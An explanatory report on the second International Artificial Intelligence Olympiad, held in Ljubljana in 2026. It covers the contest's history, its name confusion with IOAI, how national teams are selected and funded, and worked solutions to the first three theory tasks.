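# The International Winter AI Olympiad in Ljubljana, February 2026

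## What an AI olympiad is, and why two have almost the same name

The International Winter AI Olympiad was an artificial intelligence contest for secondary school students, held in Ljubljana, Slovenia, from 23 to 27 February 2026. The International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), a Ljubljana institute under the auspices of UNESCO, organised it. Every contestant sat a theory exam, called the Scientific round, and a programming exam, called the Practical round. The programming exam ran on Zindi, an online platform for data science contests. IRCAI (2026) had announced 102 students from 26 countries, but the University of Bucharest, whose representatives travelled with the Romanian team, counted 95 students from 25 countries in *Outstanding results for Romania at the International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*.

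The Ljubljana olympiad was the second edition of a contest that began in Riyadh in 2024 as the International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO). A separate and much larger contest is called the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI). Journalists have confused the two, and the organisers have done the same in their own headlines.

### National teams, individual exams

Science olympiads are yearly international contests for school students, each in one subject. The mathematics and informatics olympiads are among the best known. According to IOAI's *About* page, science olympiads are meant for the four to six best students of each country. The limit at the first IAIO was four, according to PR Newswire's *SDAIA Awards Medals to 44 Students from Over 25 Countries* (2024), a release from the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which hosted it. The students took their tests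 individually. Members of a national team at such an event travel together but compete alone, including against each other.

Countries choose their teams through national contests. North Macedonia scheduled its selection for Ljubljana on 1 February 2026, three weeks before the olympiad. The selection's website, Macedonian IAIO, recommended the 2024 theory paper as the main practice set. IOAI lets each national coordinator choose the method, provided it is fair and based on results in AI or a related subject such as mathematics, informatics or linguistics. According to IOAI's *Registration* page, contestants must be under 20 and still at school.

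About half the contestants win a medal, usually in the ratio of one gold to two silvers to three bronzes. This ratio follows from the contest rules (IOAI, 2025), which require that at least a twelfth of the field receive gold, at least a quarter gold or silver, and at least half a medal of some colour. Ties at a cutoff raise the numbers slightly. In Ljubljana, IRCAI reported, the jury gave 48 medals to a field of 95, of which 9 were gold, 15 silver and 24 bronze. Because medals depend on rank, a hard paper on which everyone scores badly produces as many as an easy one.

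### The machine learning behind the exams

Both IAIO exams deal with machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. A reader who knows half a dozen terms can follow both exams.

A *model* is a formula or program that turns an input into a prediction and contains adjustable numbers, called its parameters. Suppose a model predicts from today's weather readings whether it will rain tomorrow. Its inputs, such as air pressure, humidity and temperature, are its *features*. Choosing good features takes skill. For example, the fall in pressure over the past six hours may be more useful than the pressure at noon. This model is a *classifier* because its answer is one of two classes, rain or no rain. A model that predicts how many millimetres will fall is not a classifier, because its answer is a quantity.

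*Training* means adjusting the parameters until the predictions fit a collection of past cases, the training data. The computer measures how wrong the model is with a number called the *loss*. For a model that predicts millimetres, a common choice is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between prediction and truth, averaged over all days. A classifier usually gives a probability, and its usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single day is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave rain a probability of 80% and it rained, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If the day stayed dry, *p* is only 0.2 and the loss rises to about 1.61. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, so a model that had given the dry day a probability of 1% would have a loss of about 4.6. The standard training method, gradient descent,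 calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, changes the parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats.

A low loss on the training data proves little, because a model with enough parameters can in effect memorise a thousand past days and still be useless for predicting the next one. This failure is called overfitting. To check for it, people judge a model on *test data*, separate examples that played no part in the training. Contests often need a third set as well. At IOAI in 2025, contestants who submitted a solution saw a provisional score based on validation data, while the final score came from test data. Anyone who submits often enough will eventually get a good provisional score by luck, but that luck is unlikely to carry over to the test data.

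### Two olympiads, one month apart

IOAI is the older of the two olympiads by a month. Lora Dineva, Elena Marinova, Rositsa Dekova, Aleksandar Velinov and Iva Gumnishka started it. Its founding body, according to the regulations of IOAI (2025), was the LERAI Foundation, a non-profit registered in Bulgaria in December 2023. The first edition, in Burgas, Bulgaria, in August 2024, drew 41 teams from 32 countries and territories. The second was in Beijing in 2025. The third, in Astana, Kazakhstan, in August 2026, had teams from 108 countries, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi AI Team Wins Three International Awards at IOAI 2026*. IOAI has announced that the fourth will be in Singapore from 4 to 10 July 2027.

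IAIO began with research institutes. IRCAI (2024) named itself and ICAIRE, a centre for AI research and ethics that also works under UNESCO's auspices, as the organisers of the Riyadh edition in September 2024. *International AI Olympiad* (2025), a Saudi entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, instead lists SDAIA as the responsible organisation and mentions neither centre. IRCAI's director, the computer scientist John Shawe-Taylor, became IAIO's president, and IRCAI brought the contest to Ljubljana. Vietnam is to host the next edition.

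The early announcements make the two events easy to confuse. When Burgas closed, the headline on IOAI's *News* page was about the "First International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad", which is IAIO's name. A month later, SDAIA headed its release on Riyadh with the "First International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence", which is IOAI's. In the same release, SDAIA called Riyadh the world's first AI olympiad, although Burgas had taken place four weeks earlier. UNESCO's patronage doesn't distinguish the events either. SDAIA advertised it for Riyadh, and IOAI promised it for Astana in the slides of its *Community Meeting* (2026).

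Both olympiads have used the names "Scientific Round" and "Practical Round", but for different exams. At IAIO, the Scientific round is a theory paper, and contestants train models in the Practical round. At IOAI in Burgas, teams trained new models in the Scientific Round, with a month for the tasks at home and eight hours for those on site, according to IOAI's *2024 Tasks* page. In the Practical Round, they had four hours to make an album cover and a music video for a Bulgarian pop star using existing AI tools. A search for "the Scientific Round of the AI olympiad 2024" may therefore lead to either programming notebooks or theory questions. IOAI has since renamed its exams, and its creative round is now the Team Challenge.

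Press coverage has repeated the confusion. Polskie Radio's *Polish students excel at International Winter AI Olympiad in Slovenia* (2026), a report on the Polish medals in Ljubljana, credits one of the winners with an earlier triumph at "the first International AI Olympiad (IOAI) in Beijing in August 2025". Beijing was the second IOAI, after Burgas. The phrase also pairs the word order of IAIO's name with IOAI's abbreviation, so a reader could conclude that Ljubljana followed Beijing in the same series. The two contests have never shared an edition, though some students have competed in both.

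### Does only IAIO examine theory?

The University of Bucharest claims a bigger difference between the contests than who founded them or where they are held. It says IAIO "remains the only international Olympiad in artificial intelligence" to evaluate theoretical knowledge and practical skill systematically. That claim is specific enough to check, but the university is not neutral, because one of its two representatives in Ljubljana, Carla Crivoi, was elected there to IAIO's scientific committee.

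IOAI's 2026 syllabus sorts its 60 topics into Theory (how a method works and why), Practice (when to use it and how to program it) and Both. It marks 35 as Practice, 24 as Both and only one, underfitting and overfitting, as Theory. So IOAI expects contestants to understand some of the theory behind 25 topics, including linear regression, backpropagation and the attention mechanism that language models are built on. For the other 35, such as Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, contestants should know when to use the method but don't need to be able to explain how it works.

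A syllabus governs what students learn, though, and the contest rules govern what earns points. The 2025 rules, which IOAI published in full, provide for no theory paper. The individual contest consisted of two sessions of six hours at a computer. The three tasks of the first day continued problems that the teams had received about a month earlier; those of the second day were new. Contestants had a graphics processor for training, a short list of permitted websites and even a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to which they could put questions. They handed in code, trained models or predictions, and a computer compared the result with the truth. The score for a task came from this formula:

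normalised score = 100 × (submission − baseline) / (maximum − baseline)

The baseline is the result of a simple solution, typically one in the task statement. The maximum is the higher of the best contestant's result and 90% of the result achieved by the scientific committee's solution. In the rules' example, a contestant's model classifies 85% of cases correctly, the baseline reaches 60%, the best contestant 90% and the committee 95%. Ninety per cent of 95 is 85.5, which is less than 90, so the maximum is 90 and the contestant scores 100 × 25/30, or 83.33 points. Contestants earn no points for knowing theory or explaining their models, but theory helps at IOAI, perhaps a great deal, because someone who understands overfitting will make better choices in six hours than someone who does not.

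The 2026 contest in Astana kept to this pattern. Its timetable had two individual contests, on 4 and 6 August, and a Team Challenge with robots, but no theory exam. The format of a parallel competition, in which AI systems worked on the students' tasks, is further evidence. According to IOAI (2026), each system was to receive three problems in each of two six-hour sessions and submit solutions for automatic scoring up to 50 times per problem. A theory paper's derivations and explanations would not fit this procedure.

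Students can face a theory test on the way to IOAI. AI Singapore's *National Olympiad in AI (NOAI) 2026 Preliminary Round Assessment* (2026) shows that Singapore, which will host IOAI in 2027, opened its national olympiad three days before Ljubljana with 300 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, computing, machine learning, generative AI and problem-solving. Contestants had three hours, or 36 seconds per question. Because this theory test was part of a national contest, it does not contradict the Romanian claim.

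The university's claim is right when IAIO is compared with IOAI, the only rival open to the whole world, because IAIO gives marks for theory and IOAI does not. But the word "only" is poorly supported, because the university did not compare IAIO with the regional olympiads, which are also international. By May 2026, IOAI (2026) listed regional olympiads for Africa and for Asia and the Pacific, with a European one to follow in Serbia in 2027. A Central European olympiad was also due in Romania itself in July 2026.

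Olympiads in other sciences have long used two exams, and chemistry results give some idea of what the second one adds. At the 2026 chemistry olympiad, the correlation between theoretical and practical scores was 0.72 among 363 contestants, according to IChO's *Protocol on the Final Results* (2026). Squaring that figure gives the share of variation that the two exams have in common, about 52%. Luck on the day and uneven marking would account for some of the other 48%, so the protocol is too generous in taking all of it as confirmation that the practical exam measures something the theory paper misses. Still, the students who do best in theory are not quite the same as those who do best in the lab, and an olympiad with only one of the exams would give some of its medals to different students.

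## From Riyadh in 2024 to Ljubljana in 2026

### The first edition

SDAIA, the Saudi data authority, began work on the olympiad in June 2023, fifteen months before the first exam. The date comes from *International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*, SDAIA's entry for a prize from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. SDAIA named six partners: UNESCO, the centres ICAIRE and IRCAI, the Ministry of Education, Zindi, and Mawhiba, a Saudi foundation for gifted students.

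The contest ran from 8 to 12 September 2024, and its last two days coincided with the Global AI Summit, which SDAIA held in Riyadh. The day before the opening, Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia to host first international AI Olympiad in Riyadh* (2024) described a plan with two exam days. Students would answer scientific questions on the first and use AI to solve problems on an online platform on the second. SDAIA's PR Newswire release after the event described three days: five hours of scientific tests, then "experimental tests" on the platform, then "practical tests that determined the winners". SDAIA did not explain how the last two differed, and they may have been one programming exam spread over two days. Either way, the contest has combined theory and programming since its first edition.

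Eight students won gold, 16 silver and 20 bronze, according to Saudi Gazette's *Winners of International AI Olympiad honored in Riyadh* (2024). The overall winner was Brest Lenarčič of Slovenia. In its prize entry, SDAIA put the number of medallists at "almost 36", which contradicts its own release. That figure probably omits the gold med
allists, since the silver and bronze medals total 36.

The number of contestants is less certain. IRCAI counted 90 students from 25 countries, while *1st International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO)* (2024), a report by the Turkish state research council TÜBİTAK, gives 86, also from 25 countries. The medal count fits the Turkish figure slightly better if the jury followed the olympiad custom of giving medals to at least half the contestants, since 44 medals are enough for 86 students but one too few for 90.

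SDAIA's entry lists 24 countries but omits Turkey, although two Turkish students won bronze. Adding Turkey gives the usual total of 25. Eleven of the 24 are in Europe, most of them in or near the Balkans, and Morocco is the only one in Africa. China, Great Britain, Canada and Ukraine are not on the list. Students from those four countries won six of the nine gold medals in Ljubljana, so Lenarčič seems to have won against a weaker field than the one in his own country in 2026.

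### The missing year

After the Riyadh contest, IRCAI told readers to look forward to "IAIO 2025 in Slovenia", and SDAIA gave the same year and country in its prize entry. The contest in Slovenia was held in February 2026, seventeen months after the first. IRCAI called it the second edition, so there was none in between. In 2026, VietNamNet described IAIO as an annual event. That may be the intention, with Vietnam due to host in 2027, but the contest has not been annual so far.

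IRCAI published no reason for the gap in either its February announcement or its closing report, *IAIO 2026 Successfully Concluded* (2026). The change of organiser is one possible cause. SDAIA is a state authority that could hold the contest alongside a summit it was already organising, and its prize entry lists the project as completed in September 2024. IRCAI named neither SDAIA nor ICAIRE among its partners for 2026, so it presumably had to find new funding.

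The calendar is another possible explanation. IOAI met in Beijing in August 2025, so a winter date left about half a year between the two olympiads and made it easier for students to enter both. The Ljubljana edition was also the first to have "Winter" in its name. Both explanations are guesses.

The gap had a practical effect on the students: anyone preparing for Ljubljana had only one past theory paper to practise on.

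### Who ran and paid for Ljubljana

IRCAI, which has its office at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, organised the second edition with ACM Slovenia, the Slovenian branch of an international computing society. ACM Slovenia had already endorsed the Riyadh contest. Monika Kropej and Davor Orlić were the competition directors.

The main sponsors were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and a company called OptimalAI. IRCAI published two versions of its announcement, both dated 12 February 2026. It thanked AWS as the only main sponsor in one version and added OptimalAI in the other. OptimalAI may have joined shortly before the contest, or IRCAI may have left it out by mistake. IRCAI did not say how much either sponsor gave. Their money cannot have covered all the costs, because the Romanian delegation had to pay participation fees as well as travel.

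IRCAI also announced the support of 15 UNESCO Chairs, which are university posts or teams that UNESCO recognises, and of four professors from universities on three continents. The best known of them is Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a standard AI textbook. IRCAI did not say what their support consisted of, and it may have ranged from setting questions to agreeing to be mentioned.

John Shawe-Taylor had a larger part than any of them. He is a professor of computational statistics and machine learning at University College London, where he once headed the computer science department, and he holds a UNESCO Chair in AI. He was elected president of IAIO. VietNamNet calls him its founder, but SDAIA said in its prize entry that it had established the olympiad itself, in collaboration with the two centres. Both accounts could be partly true, if the idea was his and the money Saudi, but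 neither source says so.

He shares the governance of IAIO with a General Assembly, where the leaders of the national teams discuss the competition with its committee, and with central, scientific and technical committees. Some committee members come from the national delegations. The University of Bucharest reported that Chris Luntraru, a Romanian doctoral student, served on the technical committee in Ljubljana and won a three-year seat on the central committee while there.

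The stated aims also changed with the organiser. SDAIA said it wanted to find young talent and strengthen Saudi Arabia's global standing in data and AI. IRCAI presented the Ljubljana contest as a way to educate "the next generation of responsible AI creators". Shawe-Taylor said that the olympiad should test students' understanding of AI ethics as well as their technical skill. Kropej and Orlić wanted to demystify AI and show young people that it can solve real problems.

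The contest had covered ethics before 2026, though. The second lecture in SDAIA's 2024 preparatory course was about the effects of AI on society. A stated aim of responsibility commits an organiser to nothing unless the exams give marks for it. VietNamNet reported that the Ljubljana problems raised ethical questions, including model fairness, which concerns whether a model's errors or decisions fall evenly on different groups of people. A good answer to such a problem is evidence that a student can recognise and measure unfairness, but weaker evidence of how the student will behave as an engineer ten years later.

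### How countries chose their four

According to VietNamNet, IAIO's regulations set each country's team at four members, chosen through a strict national process. IRCAI described the contestants as winners of national AI competitions. These ranged from a single test to a contest in several stages.

Romania had one of the longest selection processes. Its team was chosen through the national stage of the country's 2025 AI olympiad, hosted by the University of Bucharest, and a final selection at another university, Politehnica Bucharest. Tribuna Învățământului's *Elevii români, medaliați la Olimpiada Internațională de Inteligență Artificială de Iarnă*, an article in a Romanian education magazine, lists the Nitro Association as a partner in that final selection. Romania also used the 2025 national olympiad to choose the eight students it sent to IOAI in Beijing, according to IOAI's *Romania's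 National AI Olympiad (ROAI) 2025 Kicks Off with Government-Backed Edition*. Interest is high for such a new subject, with 534 students registering for the local stage of the next season between 31 January and 15 February 2026. County and national stages and a training camp were to follow before teams were chosen.

Ukraine, too, held a national AI olympiad first. Its final on 3 May 2025 decided the team of four for Beijing, according to UOI's *The AI olympiad team 2025*. Three of the four, Rostyslav Yabchenko, Vladyslav Khalin and Roman Mielamud, also competed in Ljubljana. The fourth, Kyrylo Redenskyi, was one of the two team leaders there, half a year after the Beijing contest. Kseniia Strelbytska, the newcomer on the Ljubljana team, won its only gold medal.

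The United States, by contrast, sent different students to the two olympiads. USAAIO, the organisation that selects both American teams, named its four for Ljubljana on 7 December 2025, and none of them had been among the eight in Beijing. Its next contest did not start until 30 January, so it presumably chose them on earlier results. In the 2025 contest, for students in the United States and Canada, 393 people entered the first round and 76 advanced to the second, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The cutoff was 53 points out of 300. With a cutoff that low, the paper was probably very hard and most entrants had probably learned little of the material, since few schools teach the subject.

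North Macedonia selected its students with one test, held at 11 a.m. on 1 February at the computer science faculty of the university in Skopje. The late date left the chosen students little time to train together. A single test is cheap to organise and easy to understand, but students who were ill that morning or lived far from Skopje had no second chance.

Great Britain has separate selections for the two olympiads. An organisation called Cambridge Dream chose the team for Ljubljana in several stages, according to Imperial College London's *Dr Yongqiang Wen leads Team Great Britain to Gold*, an interview with the team's leader. Students who want to go to IOAI enter the UK Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence instead. CHIA, a Cambridge University centre for AI research, helped run a weekend training camp for eight of them in April. In its report on the camp, CHIA (2026) called their destination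 in Kazakhstan the "International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad", which is the name of the other contest, so a British student who relied on the name could enter the wrong selection.

Vietnam took part for the first time. The Research Institute for Innovation and Quality Assurance (RIVA) led its team, with an institute at Hanoi University of Science and Technology as scientific patron. VietNamNet reports that the four students came through a rigorous national competition, but does not describe its stages or give the number of entrants. Three of the four came from two selective schools in Hanoi, possibly because the best candidates were there or because few other schools had heard of the competition.

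IOAI has a rule against that danger. Its *Registration 2026* requires a recognised national body to run a selection contest open to every school student in the country. The requirement VietNamNet reports for IAIO concerns how demanding the selection is, not whether it is open to all. Wen, the British team leader, also described IAIO as a contest for teams from "various invited countries", so a talented student in a country without an invitation, or without anyone to take it up, has no obvious way in.

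### Preparing for an exam with one past paper

The organisers' main contribution to training was a free online course before Riyadh. SDAIA offered it through the olympiad's website to students anywhere, including those who were not competing. The Macedonian selection's website, *AI talent. Macedonian spirit*, still has the timetable, which lists eleven sessions between 22 July and 28 August 2024, usually two a week. The first two were an introduction to AI and the lecture on society. The third covered kernel methods, which compare data points using a similarity function called a kernel. Later sessions covered working with data, models that generate text or images, and evaluating what a model has learned.

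Three of the lectures covered the main kinds of machine learning. In supervised learning, the program learns from examples that come with the right answers, such as labelled photographs. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for structure in data without being given answers, for instance by sorting customers into groups with similar habits. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The other two sessions covered search, in which a program looks for a sequence of steps that leads to a goal, and the Zindi platform.

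Kernel methods are an unusual subject for school students in the second week of a first course. They require some linear algebra, and the AI products students know from daily life rarely depend on them. The subject may have come so early because Shawe-Taylor co-wrote a well-known textbook on it.

SDAIA mentioned 15 lectures in its release but called supervised learning "guided learning" and AI search "AI research", probably because the terms were translated into Arabic and back. The dated list is a better guide to what the students were taught.

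North Macedonia's students still used this course as their syllabus in 2026. Their organisers set out fifteen steps: the eleven sessions from 2024, followed by the recordings, the 2024 theory paper, the test in Skopje and the journey to Ljubljana. The plan was free, but students had to work through the mathematics largely on their own, and they could learn little from one past paper about which topics the next would cover.

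Romanian students had more help. In December 2025 the syllabus for their national olympiad, Edupedu's *Programa pentru Olimpiada Academică de Inteligență Artificială* (2025), directed them to recorded courses, including those from earlier national training camps, and to a Nitro website with practice problems they could solve all year. The syllabus came too late to affect the selection of the Ljubljana team, but the recordings show that Romania had been building up such material for some time. University teachers had also prepared the Riyadh team, which won three medals and an honourable mention, according to the University of Bucharest's *Medals obtained by Romanian pupils who were prepared by professors* (2024). Miruna Zăvelcă, who led that team, was deputy leader in Ljubljana. Even so, Lorena Danțoș, a silver medallist at the 2025 national olympiad, complained that reliable resources were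 hard to find because AI was so new as a school subject.

Hungary, one of the countries on SDAIA's 2024 list, has an older system for training informatics contestants that an AI team could use. According to Debrecen Sun's *Debrecen student among the winners at the European Girls' Olympiad in Informatics* (2025), the country's 2025 team for that olympiad trained in a talent programme of the Neumann Society, a Hungarian computing association, with help from the informatics faculty of ELTE, a university in Budapest. The state's National Talent Programme contributed money. The 2026 team also prepared at ELTE, according to D&T's *Hungarian Medals at European Girls' Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). Neither article mentions IAIO, so they do not establish that ELTE trained Hungary's AI contestants, but they do show how much a country can reuse if it already prepares students for informatics olympiads.

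A good team leader also helps during the contest. Wen, a materials researcher at Imperial College London, gave his students technical advice and emotional support, and defended their scores "where necessary". A delegation has an advantage if its leader knows enough mathematics to follow a derivation and argue that it deserves another mark.

### Who pays, and who can take part

The Nitro Association paid the Romanian team's participation fees and travel. Citadel, presumably the American investment firm, sponsored the Ukrainian team's trip, as UOI's *IAIO 2026* reports, and the Ukrainian Federation of Olympiad Programming organised it. In the United States, USAAIO thanks the trading firm Jane Street for "financial and career support" to contestants and Google for free computing power in the later rounds. Trading firms hire people who are good at mathematics and programming, so they have a reason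 to meet such students early. Jane Street's staff gave a presentation to the American team members four days after the Riyadh contest ended.

Some governments treat AI like any other school olympiad subject. Turkey sent its 2024 team through TÜBİTAK's standing programme for science olympiads, which did not have to find a sponsor each time. Romania's government backed the country's 2025 national olympiad, but an association paid for the trip to Ljubljana. The Next Web's *Romania beat far richer nations at the AI Olympiad*, an article about the country's eight medals at IOAI in 2026, stresses how little the state contributed to that success.

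Almost any teenager is eligible for IAIO. Wen gives the age limit as under 20, and SDAIA described the contest as one for students who had not yet entered university. But a student's chances of taking part depend heavily on adults, because someone has to accept the invitation, hold a selection, announce it widely enough and raise the money. In the countries described here, universities, a computing federation, private associations and companies did most of this work. A student in Bucharest could use a practice site and recorded courses and, if chosen, travel at no cost, while an equally able student elsewhere might never hear of the contest.

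The limit of four partly offsets this inequality, because a small country gets as many places as the United States, but it doesn't help countries that send nobody. IRCAI emphasised that Zindi connects more than 90,000 data and AI professionals in Africa and the Global South, yet SDAIA's list for the first edition, which also ran on Zindi, includes no country in sub-Saharan Africa.

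## The theory paper: format and tasks 1 to 4

The Scientific round in Ljubljana was a written exam of eight tasks, worth 62 marks in total. Le Ky Nam, an eighth-grader from Hanoi who won a bronze medal, told VietNamNet (2026) that contestants had five hours for it and another five for the Practical round. The question paper is public but contains no answers, so the solutions below are this report's own, not the jury's.

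### Eight tasks, 62 marks

| Task | Subject | What contestants had to do | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bandit problems | Choose one of four answers | 3 |
| 2 | Convolutional networks | Choose one of four answers | 3 |
| 3 | Differential privacy | Choose one of four answers | 3 |
| 4 | A learner that memorises | Prove an inequality | 7 |
| 5 | Positional encoding | Choose one of four answers and justify it | 7 |
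| 6 | A classifier's errors and their cost | Prove, calculate and explain | 13 |
| 7 | Novelty detection with kernels | Derive a formula, write pseudocode and prove two results | 13 |
| 8 | Putting scrambled words in order | Design a search method and prove that it works | 13 |

The three pure multiple-choice tasks carry only 9 marks. Someone who guessed all three would get 2.25 marks on average, assuming the jury deducted nothing for wrong answers (the paper mentions no deductions). The last three tasks carry 39 marks, or 63% of the total, and all three include proofs. A computer can't easily mark proofs, so people had to read them and decide how many marks to give an incomplete argument.

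The paper allowed five hours for 62 marks, or just under five minutes a mark. At that rate, a multiple-choice question should take about a quarter of an hour, Task 4 should take 34 minutes and each long task a little over an hour. A well-prepared contestant could answer the first three tasks in a few minutes and save more than half an hour for the proofs. Nam still ran out of time. He left out Task 5 on positional encoding and Task 7 on kernel methods, which carry 20 marks between them, so he can have scored at most 42 on the paper. He nevertheless won bronze and, by his own account, narrowly missed silver. Perhaps few contestants finished the paper, though Nam was the youngest member of his team and his experience may not have been typical.

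The five-hour limit predates the olympiad. IRCAI's original plan, still online under the title *AI Olympiad 2024*, was for a contest in early 2022 that would give students up to five hours for AI tasks with "unclear and possibly non-existing optimal solutions". Students would also have submitted research projects and sketched solutions to futuristic problems. The plan predates SDAIA's work on the Riyadh contest by more than a year, which supports the view that the idea came from Ljubljana. Little of the plan remains in the 2026 theory paper, where nearly every question has a definite answer, but IRCAI kept its intended audience, the world's most talented secondary school students of mathematics and statistics.

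Hungary's selection for the next IAIO uses the same mix of question types in a much shorter theory exam. The selection rules, Magyar MI Diákolimpia's *Versenyszabályzat* (2026), set one hour of theory on paper, without books or notes, and three hours of programming. Theory is therefore a quarter of the exam time in the Hungarian preliminary round, compared with half in Ljubljana.

### Where is the physics?

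In its closing report, IRCAI described the Scientific round as "demanding theoretical questions in mathematics, logic, physics, and data science". That description only partly fits the paper. All the longer tasks use mathematics, including probability, trigonometry, vectors and proof. "Data science" fairly describes Task 6, in which contestants analysed the errors of a system that sorts messages about health by urgency. No task is specifically about logic, though every proof requires it.

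The theory paper contains no physics. The nearest thing to it is the "centre of mass" in Task 7, which is the average position of a set of data points. IRCAI may have been describing the contest loosely for a general audience, or someone may have remembered the original plan, which was to apply AI in various fields of science. Before the contest, IRCAI had announced a test of theoretical and practical AI knowledge, which is closer to what the students got.

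IAIO's online lecture series, which grew out of the preparatory course for Riyadh, was the best guide to the paper. Its lectures on reinforcement learning, statistical machine learning, learning evaluation, kernel methods and AI search match the subjects of Tasks 1, 4, 6, 7 and 8, which together carry 49 of the 62 marks. The statistical machine learning lecture, which is closely related to Task 4, was not part of the original course. It went online on 10 December 2025, eleven weeks before the Ljubljana contest.

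### Task 1: the gambler's dilemma

Contestants had to choose the main difficulty in the *k*-arm bandit problem from a list. "One-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine. In the problem, a gambler faces *k* machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and has a fixed number of pulls, *T*, in which to win as much as possible. The correct answer, second on the list, is that the gambler must balance exploration (trying machines to find out how good they are) with exploitation (playing the machine that has paid best so far).

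An example with two machines shows why neither is enough alone. Suppose machine A pays one coin on 50% of pulls, machine B pays one coin on 60%, and the gambler has 1,000 pulls. Someone who knew the rates would always play B and win 600 coins on average. A gambler who only explores, by alternating between the machines to the end, wins 550 on average.

A gambler who only exploits tries each machine once and then always plays the one with the higher average. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A pays on its first pull and B does not. B's average is then 0, while A's can fall but never reaches 0, so the gambler plays A, the worse machine, for the remaining 998 pulls, which costs about 100 coins.

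A simple remedy is to pick a machine at random on 10% of pulls and play the apparent best on the rest. Once the gambler has identified B as the better machine, the random pulls lose only about 5 coins per 1,000 pulls, because about 50 of the 100 random pulls go to A, and each of those loses 0.1 coins on average.

A cleverer rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's average. A common version of the bonus is

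√(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of pulls so far and *n* the number of times the gambler has played this particular machine. Suppose that after 100 pulls the gambler has played A 90 times with an average of 0.5, and B 10 times with an average of 0.4. A's bonus is √(9.21/90), or 0.32, which gives a total of 0.82. B's is √(9.21/10), or 0.96, which gives 1.36. The rule therefore sends the gambler back to B, whose ten disappointing pulls prove very little. As the pulls on B add up, its bonus shrinks and its average counts for more.

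The other three answers are easy to rule out. Nobody can fix the best sequence of pulls in advance, because the choice of machine should depend on what the earlier pulls paid. The number of pulls is given, so there is nothing to gain by reducing it. Predicting how the payouts will change is a difficulty in some versions of the problem, but in the standard version the rates stay the same.

Task 1 needs no university mathematics. A student who had never heard of bandits could probably have worked out the answer from the words "unknown" and "known" in the correct option, if they understood that an "arm" is an action whose reward is uncertain. Justifying the square-root rule requires some probability theory, but contestants didn't need it here.

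### Task 2: how a network looks at a picture

In Task 2, contestants had to pick the one true statement out of four about convolutional layers, the components that made neural networks good at recognising images. A neural network consists of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes on the total, usually after a further simple calculation. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives only a small patch of the picture, called its receptive field.

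The layer applies the same small set of weights, the *mask*, to one patch after another. (The paper also calls the mask a kernel, which has nothing to do with the kernels in Task 7.) Take a single row of six pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right:

0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9

A mask with the weights (−1, 0, 1) subtracts the left pixel of each group of three from the right one. Moving it along the row one pixel at a time gives

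0, 9, 9, 0

The result is large only where dark meets bright, so this mask detects edges. The list of results is called a *feature map*. A different mask produces a different feature map from the same row. For example, the weights (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) give 0, 3, 6, 9, a blurred version of the row. The third statement, that a convolutional layer can have more than one feature map, is the true one because a layer can apply many masks.

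The same example shows what is wrong with the false statements. One was that the mask is the distance between neighbouring receptive fields. That distance is the stride, which was one pixel in the example. Another was that average pooling, which shrinks a picture by replacing each patch with its mean, is a convolution with trainable weights. This is partly right, because the blurring mask also computes an average. But in average pooling the weights are fixed at ⅓ (or whatever suits the size of the patch), and training never changes them.

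The last false statement was that two neurons in the same feature map have different weights. They have the same weights, which is the main advantage of the design. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels and a mask of 3 by 3, the feature map has 26 × 26 = 676 neurons, one for each position of the mask. They share only ten parameters: nine weights and one constant that each neuron adds to its total. A layer with 32 feature maps therefore needs 320 parameters. If every neuron had its own set, one map would need 6,760, and the network would have to learn to recognise an edge separately in every part of the picture.

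The arithmetic here is simple enough for a twelve-year-old, but the task is harder to reason out than the first one because even a brilliant mathematician would have to guess without knowing the term "stride". A student who had built one image classifier and read the documentation would probably have known the answer at once.

### Task 3: the price of privacy

In Task 3, a team developing a large language model uses *differential privacy* to stop it from leaking personal information. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that nobody can learn much about any one person from the result of a calculation. Contestants had to choose the best description of how this affects the model's performance.

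The guarantee has an exact definition. Take two data sets that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be the training procedure, which must involve some randomness. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two such data sets *D* and *D′* and any set *R* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) is in *R*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *R*)

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.1, the factor *e*^ε is about 1.11, so adding or changing your record can make any outcome at most 11% more likely. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.72, which is a much weaker guarantee.

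The answer the jury most likely wanted is again the second: stronger privacy reduces the model's accuracy and slows its training. A method from lecture slides by the University of Toronto makes it possible to put numbers on this. The slides deal with choosing a model from a list of candidates on the basis of *n* private records. Instead of always taking the candidate with the lowest error on those records, the method picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to

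exp(−ε *n* *L* / 2)

where *L* is the candidate's error rate. Better models are likelier choices, but no choice is certain. Changing one record moves an error rate by at most 1/*n*, which changes each weight by a factor of at most *e*^(ε/2). The sum of the weights, by which the method divides to get probabilities, also changes by at most that factor. Multiplying the two gives *e*^ε, exactly what the definition allows.

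Suppose there are 100 records and two candidates, a good model with an error rate of 10% and a worse one with 20%. The ratio of their weights is exp(ε × 100 × 0.1 / 2), or exp(5ε). With ε = 1, the odds are 148 to 1, so the method picks the good model 99.3% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the odds fall to 1.65 to 1, and it picks the good model only 62% of the time. The stronger guarantee at ε = 0.1 therefore raises the average error rate from 10.1% to 13.8%.

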